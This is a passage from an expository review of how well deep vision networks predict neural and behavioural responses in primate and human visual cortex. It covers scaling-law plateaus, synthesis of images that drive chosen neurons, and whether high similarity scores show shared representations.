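Networks from a public library differ in architecture, training images, objective and size all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference causes a trend. Gokce and Schrimpf avoided this problem by training their own. They used six families of architecture, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and changed the standard width or depth of some networks. They trained the networks on ImageNet or on EcoSet, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people. For some networks they used the whole dataset, and for others only part of it, down to a single image per category.

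The tests covered V1 and V2 with pictures of textures, V4 and IT with the Majaj and Hong recordings, and behaviour with the pattern of errors that primates make. To describe how the scores grew, the researchers fitted a power law:

$$S = S_\infty - A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ is the amount of computation used for training, and $S_\infty$ is the score that the curve approaches but never reaches. $A$ is the distance from that limit when $C$ is 1, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the distance shrinks. With $C$ in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations, the fitted curves were

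$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

For a network trained with $10^{19}$ operations, $C$ is $10^6$. Then $C^{-0.16}$ is 0.110, which puts the neural score 0.06 below its limit, at 0.42. Doing the same for other amounts gives:

| Operations used for training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
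| $10^{22}$ | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| $10^{25}$ | 0.47 | 0.73 |

A thousandfold increase in operations, from $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$, adds only 0.04 to the neural score but 0.21 to the behavioural one. The largest training runs in the study probably used around $10^{20}$ operations, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

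Ten times more computation closes about 31 per cent of the remaining distance to the neural limit, but only 13 per cent of the distance to the behavioural one. The neural score stalls because its limit is low and the networks get close to it quickly. The behavioural score can in principle become perfect, but it improves so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take about $10^{32}$ operations, far more than anyone has used to train a network.

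The curves also help explain why the 2014 trend looked promising. The networks of that time were on the steep part of the neural curve, where better recognition almost always came with better IT predictivity. Across the 600 networks, behavioural scores continued to track accuracy closely, while neural scores flattened.

### More images or more weights?

Enlarging the network and adding training images both improved the match to the brain, but adding images helped more. When Gokce and Schrimpf trained networks of different sizes on all the available images, the average of the neural and behavioural scores approached a limit of 0.44. When they varied the number of images instead, the limit was 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet.

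They also fitted both factors together, with $N$ for the number of weights and $D$ for the number of training images the network has seen:

$$1 - S = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the part of the mismatch that no amount of scale removes. The other two terms are the costs of having too few weights and too few images. Computation is limited, and training a network with twice as many weights on the same images costs roughly twice as much, as does training the same network on twice as many images. The best use of a fixed budget is therefore the point where a small percentage increase in $N$ would reduce the mismatch by exactly as much as the same percentage increase in $D$:

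$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As the budget grows, this balance requires $N^{\alpha}$ and $D^{\beta}$ to grow in proportion. Gokce and Schrimpf found that the best number of images grows as $C^{0.7}$ and the best number of weights as $C^{0.3}$, which implies that $\alpha$ is about 2.3 times as large as $\beta$. The shortfall from having too few weights therefore shrinks much faster as weights are added than the shortfall from having too few images does as images are added. With ten times as much computation, it is best to use about five times as many images and twice as many weights.

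But extra images help only if they are varied. Gokce and Schrimpf trained a small ResNet on several other collections. It scored about where the curves for ImageNet and EcoSet predicted when trained on 11 million photographs from a larger version of ImageNet, but below those curves when trained on Places365, which has 1.8 million pictures of scenes. Training on 1.2 million pictures of handwritten digits hardly improved the match. These pictures contain little more than strokes on a plain background, so a network can learn to name the digits without learning much that the visual cortex would need.

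The benefit also differed between areas. It was smallest in V1, larger in V2 and V4, larger again in IT, and largest for behaviour. Differences in the test images probably don't explain this order. The V1 and V2 tests used textures and the others used objects, but Gokce and colleagues later found the same order in TVSD, which used the same photographs for every area. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy and neural predictivity was 0.62 in V1, 0.78 in V4 and 0.82 in IT. Early areas respond to simple features that a network learns from little data, or even has before training.

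None of the alternatives that Gokce and Schrimpf tried got past the neural plateau. ResNets trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method, levelled off as the supervised networks had. Further training on images altered to cause mistakes raised scores, but only along the existing curve. Another 94 networks trained by other groups, including CLIP and DINOv2, also levelled off, even though some had been trained on far more images.

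### The plateau in other recordings

The 2025 curves were based on a few hundred neural sites and some rather artificial images. Gokce and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in 2026 on eight datasets, including TVSD, human fMRI, EEG and MEG. They fitted the curves to the same collection of over 600 networks and checked them against 12 larger networks. The largest of these used about 5,000 times as much computation, by their measure, as the largest network in the original collection.

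The scores rose and then levelled off with every recording method, reaching a higher plateau for electrodes and fMRI than for EEG and MEG. The larger networks' scores followed the fitted curves, although their architectures and objectives differed from those of the networks used for the fit. Scoring with RSA instead of regression gave the same overall pattern, though it was less distinct when the researchers did not fit a mapping first.

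Architectures whose scores differed widely after little training scored similarly after more. With enough training, some vision transformers overtook CORnet-S, which had led when training images were scarce. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP scored about the same despite large differences in size and training data. A ResNet trained on altered images did best on recordings dominated by early visual areas, while Qwen3-VL, which processes both images and text, did best on fMRI and MEG, but their average scores were close.

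This convergence supports half of the strong claim, because networks with different designs reach similar scores when they have enough data. The plateau provides no evidence for the other half, that these networks arrive at the brain's representation.

### Can training on brain recordings raise the plateau?

Training on brain recordings might supply anything that ordinary training leaves out. Gokce and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an already trained network on a new goal. They fitted the usual linear mapping from network to brain and froze it, then adjusted the network's weights to reduce the error in the predicted brain responses. They alternated batches of brain data with batches of ImageNet photographs so that the network would still be able to classify objects.

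The average noise-corrected correlation rose only slightly, from 0.529 to 0.535 for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and from 0.539 to 0.547 for a larger transformer. ViT-S also became less accurate on ImageNet, falling from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Convolutional networks gained little or nothing, and more aggressive training made the match worse.

The gain is small but seems to be real. Training on one dataset usually improved the scores on others, even across recording methods. Training on the Natural Scenes Dataset, for instance, improved scores on EEG recordings from different people. Pairing the photographs with the wrong brain responses removed the benefit. Recordings from later visual areas helped more than those from early areas. The gains kept growing with the number of recorded images, except in the noisiest EEG dataset. Gokce and colleagues conclude that the plateau comes from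 the training signal rather than the architecture. They may be right, but an improvement of 0.006 is weak evidence, and nobody has yet used this method to raise a network's score far above the plateau.

### How much depends on the mapping?

The largest gains came from fitting the mapping with more recorded images, without changing the network. Gokce and colleagues found that the score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of images doubled.

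The noise ceiling corrects for noise in the test responses, but not in the responses used to fit the mapping. In TVSD and three of the human datasets, participants saw each fitting image only once. With noisy responses and a hundred million weights to estimate, the mapping misses features that the network contains, and fitting on more images helps by averaging out the noise.

For four of the human datasets, the fitted curves approach a perfect score of 1.0 as the number of images grows indefinitely. For TVSD the limit is above 0.9, and for the Natural Scenes Dataset it is around 0.8. But getting close to these limits would take far more images. In the noisiest EEG dataset, the exponent is about 0.05, so halving the distance to the limit would take about a million times as many.

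A better-designed mapping also helped. Gokce and colleagues built one that uses attention, a mechanism that learns which parts of an image's representation to draw on. Most of it is shared between subjects, and only the last linear step is separate for each subject and area, so it needs about a tenth as many weights as the usual mapping. The scores were:

| Dataset | Linear mapping for each subject | Shared attention mapping |
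|---|---|---|
| TVSD | 0.801 | 0.846 |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 0.693 | 0.724 |
| THINGS-fMRI | 0.458 | 0.487 |
| THINGS-EEG1 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| THINGS-EEG2 | 0.447 | 0.434 |
| THINGS-MEG | 0.453 | 0.414 |
| Average | 0.516 | 0.527 |

The average rose by 0.011, nearly twice as much as ViT-S gained from fine-tuning on brain data, though the averages cover slightly different datasets. The attention mapping is also more flexible than a linear one, so some of the predictive accuracy may come from the mapping rather than the network.

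### Studies that found steady gains

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, varying network size, training length and image type, and used them to predict human fMRI responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset and MEG responses in THINGS. Unlike most studies of the ventral stream, theirs included areas as far forward as the prefrontal cortex.

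Larger networks scored higher. The table shows the average correlation with fMRI for four networks trained on the same 1.7 billion images:

| Network | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The scores look low because they are averaged over a large part of the cortex and not corrected for noise. DINOv3 reached 0.45 in the best voxel.

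Network size mattered most in the prefrontal areas and least in V1 and V2. The largest network reached half of its final average score after about 2 per cent of training, or some 800 million images. Early visual areas reached half of their final scores sooner, prefrontal areas took the longest, and the time an area needed had a correlation of 0.91 with its distance from V1. The slow areas were also the ones that expand most between infancy and adulthood. Raugel and colleagues suggest that such networks might serve as a model of how the visual system develops, though all their brain data came from adults.

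To test whether the type of image matters, they trained three identical networks on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope pictures of cells. All three kinds of training improved the match, but ordinary photographs improved it most, in V1 as well as in the prefrontal cortex. This fits the results for handwritten digits and scenes. Satellite and cell images share some low-level statistics with everyday scenes, but they don't show the objects and people that human brains deal with.

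In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 594 vision networks and 36 language models with fMRI data from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which is related to RSA and also needs no fitted mapping. For the vision networks, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.53 with brain similarity, so it accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation in similarity. For the language models, which received captions instead of pictures, the correlation between language-test performance and brain similarity was 0.89.

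Shen and colleagues also followed a family of convolutional networks through training and found that brain similarity reached 85 per cent of its maximum after a fifth of the training, while accuracy improved later and more gradually. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards good performance. The fact that similarity rose first is weak evidence for that, because any network has to develop useful features before its last layer can use them to classify images correctly.

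### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Networks | Brain data | Trend as networks improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, 2023 | 104 on Brain-Score, 135 on face-patch recordings | macaque IT | falls |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | Brain-Score networks and several hundred from TIMM | macaque IT | rises, then falls |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | over 600, trained for the study | macaque V1, V2, V4, IT | levels off |
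| Gokce and colleagues | the same, plus 12 larger ones | macaque and human, eight datasets | levels off |
| Raugel and colleagues | eight versions of DINOv3 | human fMRI and MEG | rises |
| Shen and colleagues | 594 for vision, from TIMM | human fMRI, whole cortex | rises |

Studies that report growth and studies that report a plateau differ largely in how they describe similar results. In the DINOv3 series, each network is about four times larger than the last, and the score rises by 0.005, then 0.004, then 0.002. A network with fifty times more weights scores 11 per cent higher. These gains are statistically reliable, but they shrink as they would if the scores were approaching a limit. Shen and colleagues also describe diminishing returns. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of brain areas, since the match to the prefrontal cortex improves most with scale and the macaque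 recordings don't include that area.

The decline is harder to reconcile with the other results. Linsley and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both used TIMM networks, but Linsley and colleagues found a decline among the best networks, while Shen and colleagues found an overall rise. Both findings could be true, because a positive correlation across all networks can hide a decline among the best few. The type of recording may also matter, since two networks that differ in how well they predict single sites in IT might predict fMRI voxels, which average over many neurons, equally well.

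The power law can't settle the question, because its formula only allows scores to rise towards a limit. A modest decline would look like scatter around the plateau. Gokce and colleagues separately measured the correlation between accuracy and neural predictivity among networks with at least 40 per cent accuracy. It was 0.67 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on EcoSet. But Linsley and colleagues place the turning point at about 70 per cent, so much of this range lies below it. The correlation analysis also left out networks like EVA-02, whose accuracy is superhuman.

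On balance, the plateau is the best-supported finding. It appears in networks that differ in known ways, in two species and with every recording method. The evidence for the decline comes only from macaque IT, and from networks that differ in many uncontrolled ways. The decline may still be real for networks tuned for extremely high accuracy on ImageNet, since some of that accuracy may come from backgrounds and other cues that IT neurons ignore.

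### What a plateau can mean

One possibility is that the networks have the wrong objective. Networks trained on the usual objectives all match the brain about equally well, so these objectives might all leave out something the visual cortex has to do, such as guiding movement. Training on brain recordings improves the match slightly, which is consistent with this because it shows that ordinary training misses some features useful for predicting the brain.

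The training data could also be the limit. Nearly all the networks behind these curves learned from still photographs, while a brain learns from continuous vision combined with sound, touch and movement. Adding more photographs wouldn't supply these, just as adding more handwritten digits did not make up for the lack of objects. Gokce and Schrimpf note that other kinds of training data might scale better.

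The networks may instead have kept improving without the score rising. This is at least part of the explanation, because the same network can score much higher when researchers fit the mapping on more images. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) measured how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and found that, with linear prediction, the best networks predicted it as well or better in almost every visual region. Once a network outscores a human brain on a test, that test can do little to show that a later network is more brain-like. Such a score also doesn't show that the network has the brain's representation, since the network may score well only because it provides more features, with less noise, than a brain scan does.

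The plateau may not extend beyond vision. *OmniMouse* (2026), a study of scaling in models of mouse neurons, notes that researchers have not agreed on whether the usual scaling laws apply to single-neuron recordings. It contrasts the plateau in the visual cortex with a 2023 study in which predictions of fMRI responses to language and sound kept improving with scale. The models in the 2023 study may have been further from their limit, as vision networks were in 2014.

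## Can a network be used to design images that drive chosen neurons?

Every score so far comes from images that researchers picked in advance, and a network can predict neurons' responses to such images without detecting the same features as the neurons. Suppose a V4 neuron responds to curved outlines and a network unit responds to fur. If most of the curved things in the photographs are animals, the regression can give the fur unit a large weight, and its predictions will stay accurate on new photographs of the same kind.

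Using the network to design the image is a harder test. The experimenter searches for an image that the network predicts will drive the neuron very strongly, shows it to the animal and records the neuron's response. In the example, the search would probably produce a picture full of fur, and if it contained no curves the neuron would hardly respond. A designed image can also test whether the network correctly predicts responses stronger than any in the data used for fitting.

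### From the predicted response back to the pixels

The procedure goes like this:

1. A monkey views natural images while electrodes record, and the researchers fit the usual mapping from a network layer to each neural site. Network and mapping together now give a predicted response $\hat{y}(x)$ for any image $x$, including images that nobody has made yet.
2. A program starts from some image, such as random noise, and calculates how the prediction would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This list of numbers is the gradient, $\nabla_x \hat{y}(x)$.
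3. The program changes all the pixels by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the prediction:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \hat{y}(x)$$

4. It repeats this many times, keeping every pixel within the range that a screen can show.
5. The monkey sees the finished image, and the researchers compare the recorded response with the prediction and with the responses to natural images.

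The calculation is the same backpropagation that trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The earlier 3×3 edge filter, with −1 in the left column and +1 in the right, gives a response of 0.6 to a faint edge with left pixels at 0.4 and right pixels at 0.6. The gradient is −1 for each left pixel and +1 for each right one, so a step of 0.1 moves them to 0.3 and 0.7 and doubles the response to 1.2. Three more steps produce a sharp edge and a response of 3, the highest possible. In a deep network the gradient changes along with the image, so the program has to recalculate it at every step, and it may get stuck at an image that produces a stronger response than similar images but not the strongest possible.

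### Controlling sites in V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, tried this on 107 neural sites in V4 in three macaques. The natural images showed rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds, while the synthesised images were abstract patterns of shapes with nothing a person could name.

One goal was to drive a single site as hard as possible. At the median site, the synthesised images raised the firing rate 39 per cent above the highest rate from any of the natural images.

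The other goal was to drive one site while holding the others down. For this, the program maximised the target's share of the predicted activity:

$$S = \frac{e^{\hat{y}_t}}{\sum_i e^{\hat{y}_i}}$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction for the target site, and the sum runs over all the sites, including the target. If the target's prediction is 3 and two other sites have predictions of 2 and 1, the score is 0.67. Raising all three by the same amount leaves the score at 0.67, so an image doesn't score higher by exciting every site equally. Lowering the other two to 0 raises the score to 0.91.

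The method could drive one site and suppress the others even when their receptive fields (the parts of the visual field they respond to) overlapped. The image then has to contain something that one site prefers and its neighbours don't, which is harder than putting a pattern in one place and leaving the rest blank, as the program could do if the fields were separate. For most targets, the other sites became quieter but not silent, and Bashivan and colleagues call the method "not yet perfect".

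### How far the predictions fell short

The model explained about 89 per cent of the explainable variance in V4 responses to natural images and about 54 per cent in responses to the synthesised images.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* examined this gap in the same recordings with 38 networks. A mapping from ResNet-50, fitted on natural images, predicted responses to other natural images with a correlation above 0.6 at 85 per cent of the sites and below 0.4 at none. For the synthesised images, the correlation was above 0.6 at only 38 per cent of the sites and below 0.4 at 40 per cent. These figures include only sites with reliable responses, so noise in the recordings can't explain most of the drop.

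A designed image can drive a neuron more strongly than natural images do even when the predicted response is far off. If the best natural image gives 50 spikes per second and a designed image is predicted to give 100, a real response of 70 is still a gain of 40 per cent. The gradient has to point in roughly the right direction, but the predicted size of the response can be wrong. The predictions are also likely to be somewhat too high, because a search for the highest predictions tends to find images for which the mapping overestimates the response.

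The synthesised images revealed differences between layers that were not apparent with natural images. At many sites, ResNet-50's first layer predicted responses to natural images almost as well as its best layer did, while later layers were clearly better on the synthesised images. This is a reason to distrust layer assignments based on natural images alone.

It is less clear what kind of network would close the gap. Some networks are much better than others at recognising objects in drawings, odd settings or distorted photographs, but none of the common tests of this ability indicated which networks would predict neurons' responses to the synthesised images well. Networks trained to resist tiny image changes designed to cause mistakes often did better, though the most resistant ones were not reliably the best.

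### Searching without a model of the neuron

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a neuron's firing to guide the search for images that drive it. Their method, XDream, uses a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a colour image. Each experiment began with 40 random greyscale textures. After the monkey had seen them, the program kept the ten lists whose images had produced the most spikes. It then made 30 new lists by mixing and randomly altering existing ones, favouring those whose images had produced strong responses. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

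In six monkeys, the response to the generated images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments on IT. The strongest responses to generated and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the generated image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. Repeated searches with one neuron that preferred monkeys' faces and torsos produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Another site responded best to photographs of a worker who visited the animals daily in a mask and gown, and the images generated for that site somewhat resembled the worker.

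A successful search shows that the generator can produce an image the neuron responds to strongly. Unlike the V4 experiment, it doesn't test whether a network's features match the neuron's, because no mapping had to predict the neuron's response. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated the method on the units of artificial networks. The search doesn't need access to a unit's weights, so it also works for neurons.

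The generator, however, limits the search to images built from a recognition network's features. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that it was trained to turn the activity of a late layer in that network back into ImageNet photographs. Ponce and colleagues also used the corresponding layer of AlexNet to find photographs close to a neuron's generated image, and these drove the neuron more than distant ones did. They caution that this doesn't make the layer the best model of IT. They also report that the generated images could drive neurons more strongly than images optimised through network models of those neurons, so the models had missed something that could be found from the neurons' own responses.

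Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran the search with two generators side by side. DeePSim, the kind used in 2019, mostly draws textures and fragments, and BigGAN draws whole, realistic objects. A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly:

| Area | Successful searches with DeePSim | Successful searches with BigGAN |
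|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

When the researchers ran the same searches on units in a convolutional network, DeePSim produced stronger responses than BigGAN at every layer, including the last, which classifies the object. Many sites in posterior IT responded about equally to the final images from the two generators. The searches therefore revealed a difference between brain and network at the stage where the two are supposed to match. These sites may be responding to features the images share rather than to whole objects. For one site, DeePSim produced a curved brown surface and BigGAN produced a bird on grass, whose neck had much the same curve.

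### Face, place and body areas in people

Some areas of human visual cortex, such as the fusiform face area, respond most to particular categories. Researchers identified these preferences with a few hundred pictures, so an untested non-face image might drive the face area more strongly than any face.

Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, used networks to look for such images. They scanned four people with fMRI as they viewed 185 images at least 20 times each, and fitted mappings from the networks to the average response of the face, place and body areas. Predictions from ResNet-50 correlated with one person's responses at 0.82 when the mapping was fitted to other people's data. Predictions by professors who had published on these areas correlated at 0.77.

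The researchers then ran about 3.5 million photographs through the model. For each area, the 5,000 images with the highest predicted responses all belonged to the expected category, as did images synthesised with a generator. To check that the method could give a different answer, the researchers applied it to units in AlexNet that had seemed to prefer faces in a short test. Of the top images for those units, 85 per cent were not faces.

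Nobody scanned a person looking at the winning images, because Ratan Murty and colleagues had planned to do so only if the search turned up an exception, and it didn't. If some unusual object does excite the face area but the model fails to predict it, the search would miss that object. The synthesis result in particular therefore shows only what the model predicts.

In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) used models built from the Natural Scenes Dataset to choose photographs and synthesise images for a face area, a body area and a word area. They then scanned six new people viewing the images. Images predicted to produce the strongest responses drove the target areas more than images predicted to produce average ones, and the difference was larger where the model was more accurate. But the synthesised images did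 no better than the best photographs in the face and body areas, and significantly worse in the word area. They did better only in two areas the researchers had not targeted, one for faces and one for bodies. This is weaker control than in V4, though fMRI is a much coarser measure, and the synthesised images were compared with the top 40 of 72,000 photographs.

The newest study, *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026), synthesised two-second videos to drive areas that process motion and social interaction, as well as the face, place and body areas. The program varied a text description, generated a video from it and kept the descriptions whose videos had the highest predicted response. Movement raised the predicted response over a still frame by 0.61 in the motion area MT and by 0.14 in the face area. The same model guided the search and scored the results, so these are predictions that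 still need to be tested in an experiment.

Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks from scratch to reproduce fMRI responses in four visual areas, without category labels. The networks predicted the responses about as well as a network trained on ImageNet. Units in the face area's network came to detect heads, and units in the word area's network came to detect signboards. Most of this selectivity survived when the researchers removed all images of the preferred category from training. They conclude that these areas respond to general visual patterns that are common in faces or words but also occur elsewhere. However, they tested selectivity in the networks, not directly in the brain.

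| Study | Target | Did a brain respond to the chosen or designed images? |
|---|---|---|
| Bashivan and colleagues | macaque V4 | yes |
| Ponce and colleagues | macaque IT and V1 | yes, but without a model of the neuron |
| Wang and Ponce | macaque V1, V4 and posterior IT | yes, but without a model of the neuron |
| Ratan Murty and colleagues | human face, place and body areas | not tested |
| Gu and colleagues | human face, body and word areas | yes |
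| Tang and colleagues | human visual areas, with video | not tested |
| Khosla and Wehbe | human face, body, word and place areas | not tested |

### Do designed images escape the confounds?

An image can drive a neuron without isolating the feature that the neuron responds to. If a network's units respond to both fur and curves, following the gradient adds both to the image. A V4 neuron that responds to curves will then fire, and the experiment will count as a success for the network even though its prediction depended largely on fur. Generators add to the problem because they are trained on photographs. When BigGAN makes an image for the face area, the eyes, skin and hair appear in their usual places, so researchers can't tell which of them mattered. Khosla and Wehbe's results make this a practical worry, since general patterns and faces usually occur together.

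Defenders of the method can reply that the V4 images looked nothing like the photographs used to fit the mapping. The drop in accuracy partly supports them. If the synthesised images had kept every correlation the mapping relied on, its predictions should have been about as accurate as they were for natural images. They were much less accurate, so the images must have broken some of those correlations, and the remaining control can't have depended entirely on them. This reply is much weaker for the human studies, where most of the images were photographs or close imitations of them.

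The same drop also shows that part of the original score depended on the kind of image. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* also tried the reverse, fitting the mapping on the synthesised images. That mapping predicted responses to other synthesised images better but hardly worked on natural ones. If the layer contained the V4 features, one set of weights should work for both kinds of image. It's possible that such weights exist but neither set of images was varied enough to find them.

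The V4 result is still better evidence of shared features than a high score on photographs alone. The predicted and real responses rose together in images unlike any used for the fit, and selectively enough to separate neighbouring sites. The result is much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because the gradient depends only on how the predicted response changes with the pixels. Two systems with the same responses to pixels would lead to the same image even if their internal steps were quite different, so a strictly feedforward network could lead to the right image even if V4 reached its response through recurrent connections.

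## Could a network unlike the brain score just as well?

A high score is evidence that a network shares the brain's representation only if networks without that representation tend to score lower. If almost any large network trained on photographs can predict IT responses, a particular network's success is weak evidence of a shared representation.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, makes this precise:

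$$\frac{P(\text{shared} \mid \text{high score})}{P(\text{unshared} \mid \text{high score})} = \frac{P(\text{shared})}{P(\text{unshared})} \times \frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{shared})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{unshared})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a network that shares the brain's representation has a 0.9 chance of a high score, and one that doesn't has a 0.6 chance. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing a high score, put the probability of a shared representation at 60 per cent. If a network that doesn't share the representation had only a 0.1 chance of a high score, the ratio would be 9 and the probability 90 per cent.

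More high scores help only if they are independent. It takes six independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, to raise even odds above 10 to 1. Results from similar networks tested on the same recordings are far from independent. Cadieu and colleagues, for example, found that two networks did well and badly on almost the same sites.

Nobody knows how strongly a score of 0.6 indicates that a network works like the brain. Researchers can get some idea by checking how often different networks reach the same score, and by scoring networks against a system whose workings they already know.

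### Nine networks with nearly the same score

The nine architectures Storrs and colleagues studied have between 25 and 825 processing steps and between 1.2 million and 138 million weights. The least accurate makes more than four times as many mistakes on ImageNet as the most accurate.

The researchers compared them with fMRI from 24 people, using a version of RSA with fitted weights. They reduced each layer to 100 principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most across natural photographs. They then weighted the components so that the distances between images matched those in human IT as closely as possible, and combined the layers in a similar way. They tested the result on people and images left out of the fit.

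The researchers used each layer's full activity without reweighting it, and fitted only the combination of layers. Untrained networks then explained 12 per cent of the explainable variance on average. Either training the networks or fitting within layers raised this to about 20 per cent, and doing both raised it to 48 per cent. After both, the networks differed from one another no more than the people did. When the networks were trained but not fitted within layers, 8 of the 36 pairs differed by more than that.

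Fitting therefore raised the scores and hid differences between the networks. The fit was fairly restricted, with one set of weights for all of IT. Ordinary regression fits separate weights for each site, so it could hide even more differences.

The same networks also matched V1 well after fitting to V1, although V1 and IT represent the images very differently. One person's V1 distances correlated at 0.38 with the group's V1 distances, but at only 0.16 with the group's IT distances. The fit gave more weight to early layers for V1 and to later layers for IT, as it should for a good model of the ventral stream. However, this order was absent before fitting, when the match with IT peaked on average 56 per cent of the way through the networks and the match with V1 peaked at 59 per cent.

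All nine networks were convolutional and had learned to name objects in ImageNet, so they may really have similar representations. Storrs and colleagues conclude that the properties the networks share matter more than their differences. The scores can't show whether the brain has these properties too.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

Nobody can check whether the network that scores highest against a real brain is the one most similar to it. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) made this check possible by using an artificial network in place of the brain.

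One study took 3,000 units from each layer of a target network and treated them as neurons, using the object images from the Majaj and Hong experiments. It then scored six candidate networks against these units. Three candidates were convolutional, and the others were the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither attention nor ordinary convolutional layers. One candidate always had the same architecture and training images as the target, usually with different starting weights. Because of this match, and because the target's responses contained no noise, the task was much easier than identifying the architecture of a brain.

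With regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a different one scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. ResNet18 has no recurrent connections, yet its best match was sometimes CORnet-S, which does. A neuroscientist who got that result from a brain area might wrongly conclude that the area was recurrent.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure related to RSA that needs no fitted mapping, gave the right architecture the highest score for every target. The margin was sometimes narrow, but it widened when the researchers used all the target's units instead of 3,000. Electrode studies typically have only a few hundred sites.

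In practice, no candidate will match the brain in every detail, and researchers want to know about general features of its architecture, such as whether it does anything like attention. Han and colleagues therefore left out the candidate that exactly matched the target and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. With CKA, they did not differ significantly for 7 layers each of a convolutional target, ResNet34, and a transformer target, ViT-L/16.

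The test images also mattered. Candidates were harder to tell apart with 135 pictures of textures and noise than with pictures of objects or ordinary photographs. Brain-Score uses those 135 pictures for V1 and V2, so its scores for these areas may be especially poor at separating networks. (The other image sets had about 3,000 pictures each, so the small number may be part of the problem.)

Han and colleagues also scored 15 networks on real macaque recordings. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.016 in IT and 0.023 in V4. Conwell and colleagues found similarly small differences among 224 networks they compared on human fMRI. AlexNet predicted the macaque's visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet with different starting weights. Part of this similarity may come from the noise correction, which only the brain scores need. Taken at face value, the similarity means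 a network with exactly the brain's architecture might score no higher than AlexNet.

CKA could distinguish networks that regression could not, so their representations did differ. Without the CKA result, someone who believes the strong claim could count the regression result as support, because if different architectures arrive at the same representation, a method that compares representations should not be able to tell them apart.

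Other studies have also found that models can predict neural responses well without reproducing the mechanism behind them. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish with a known neural circuit. An automated search found models that predicted the simulated neurons extremely well on the usual test data but failed on new kinds of stimuli. The search recovered the mechanism only when the researchers supplied information about the circuit's structure. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* reports that networks trained directly on responses from human visual areas could predict those responses accurately without the kind of representational hierarchy usually attributed to the cortex.

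### Why a large variety of features helps

Having many different features raises a network's score under linear regression. Suppose images vary in 100 unrelated and equally important ways, and a brain area responds to 10 of them. A network that represents 10 of the 100 at random will share one with the brain area on average, so regression will explain about 10 per cent of the area's responses. A network that represents 60 at random will share six on average and explain about 60 per cent, although it is no more likely to represent the brain's features than any others. The other 54 features barely lower the score, because regression can give them weights close to zero if there are enough images.

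Real networks don't have a countable list of features, so researchers use effective dimensionality:

$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of a layer's activity along one principal component. If four components each have a variance of 4, the effective dimensionality is 16² / 64 = 4. If their variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same but the effective dimensionality is 256 / 172 = 1.5, because one component accounts for most of the variance.

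Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, examined 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks and found that layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted macaque IT better. This held among both trained and untrained networks, and when they compared only layers at the same position in the same architecture. They found a similar relationship in human fMRI and with RSA, but not in macaque V1, where the test images were simple textures.

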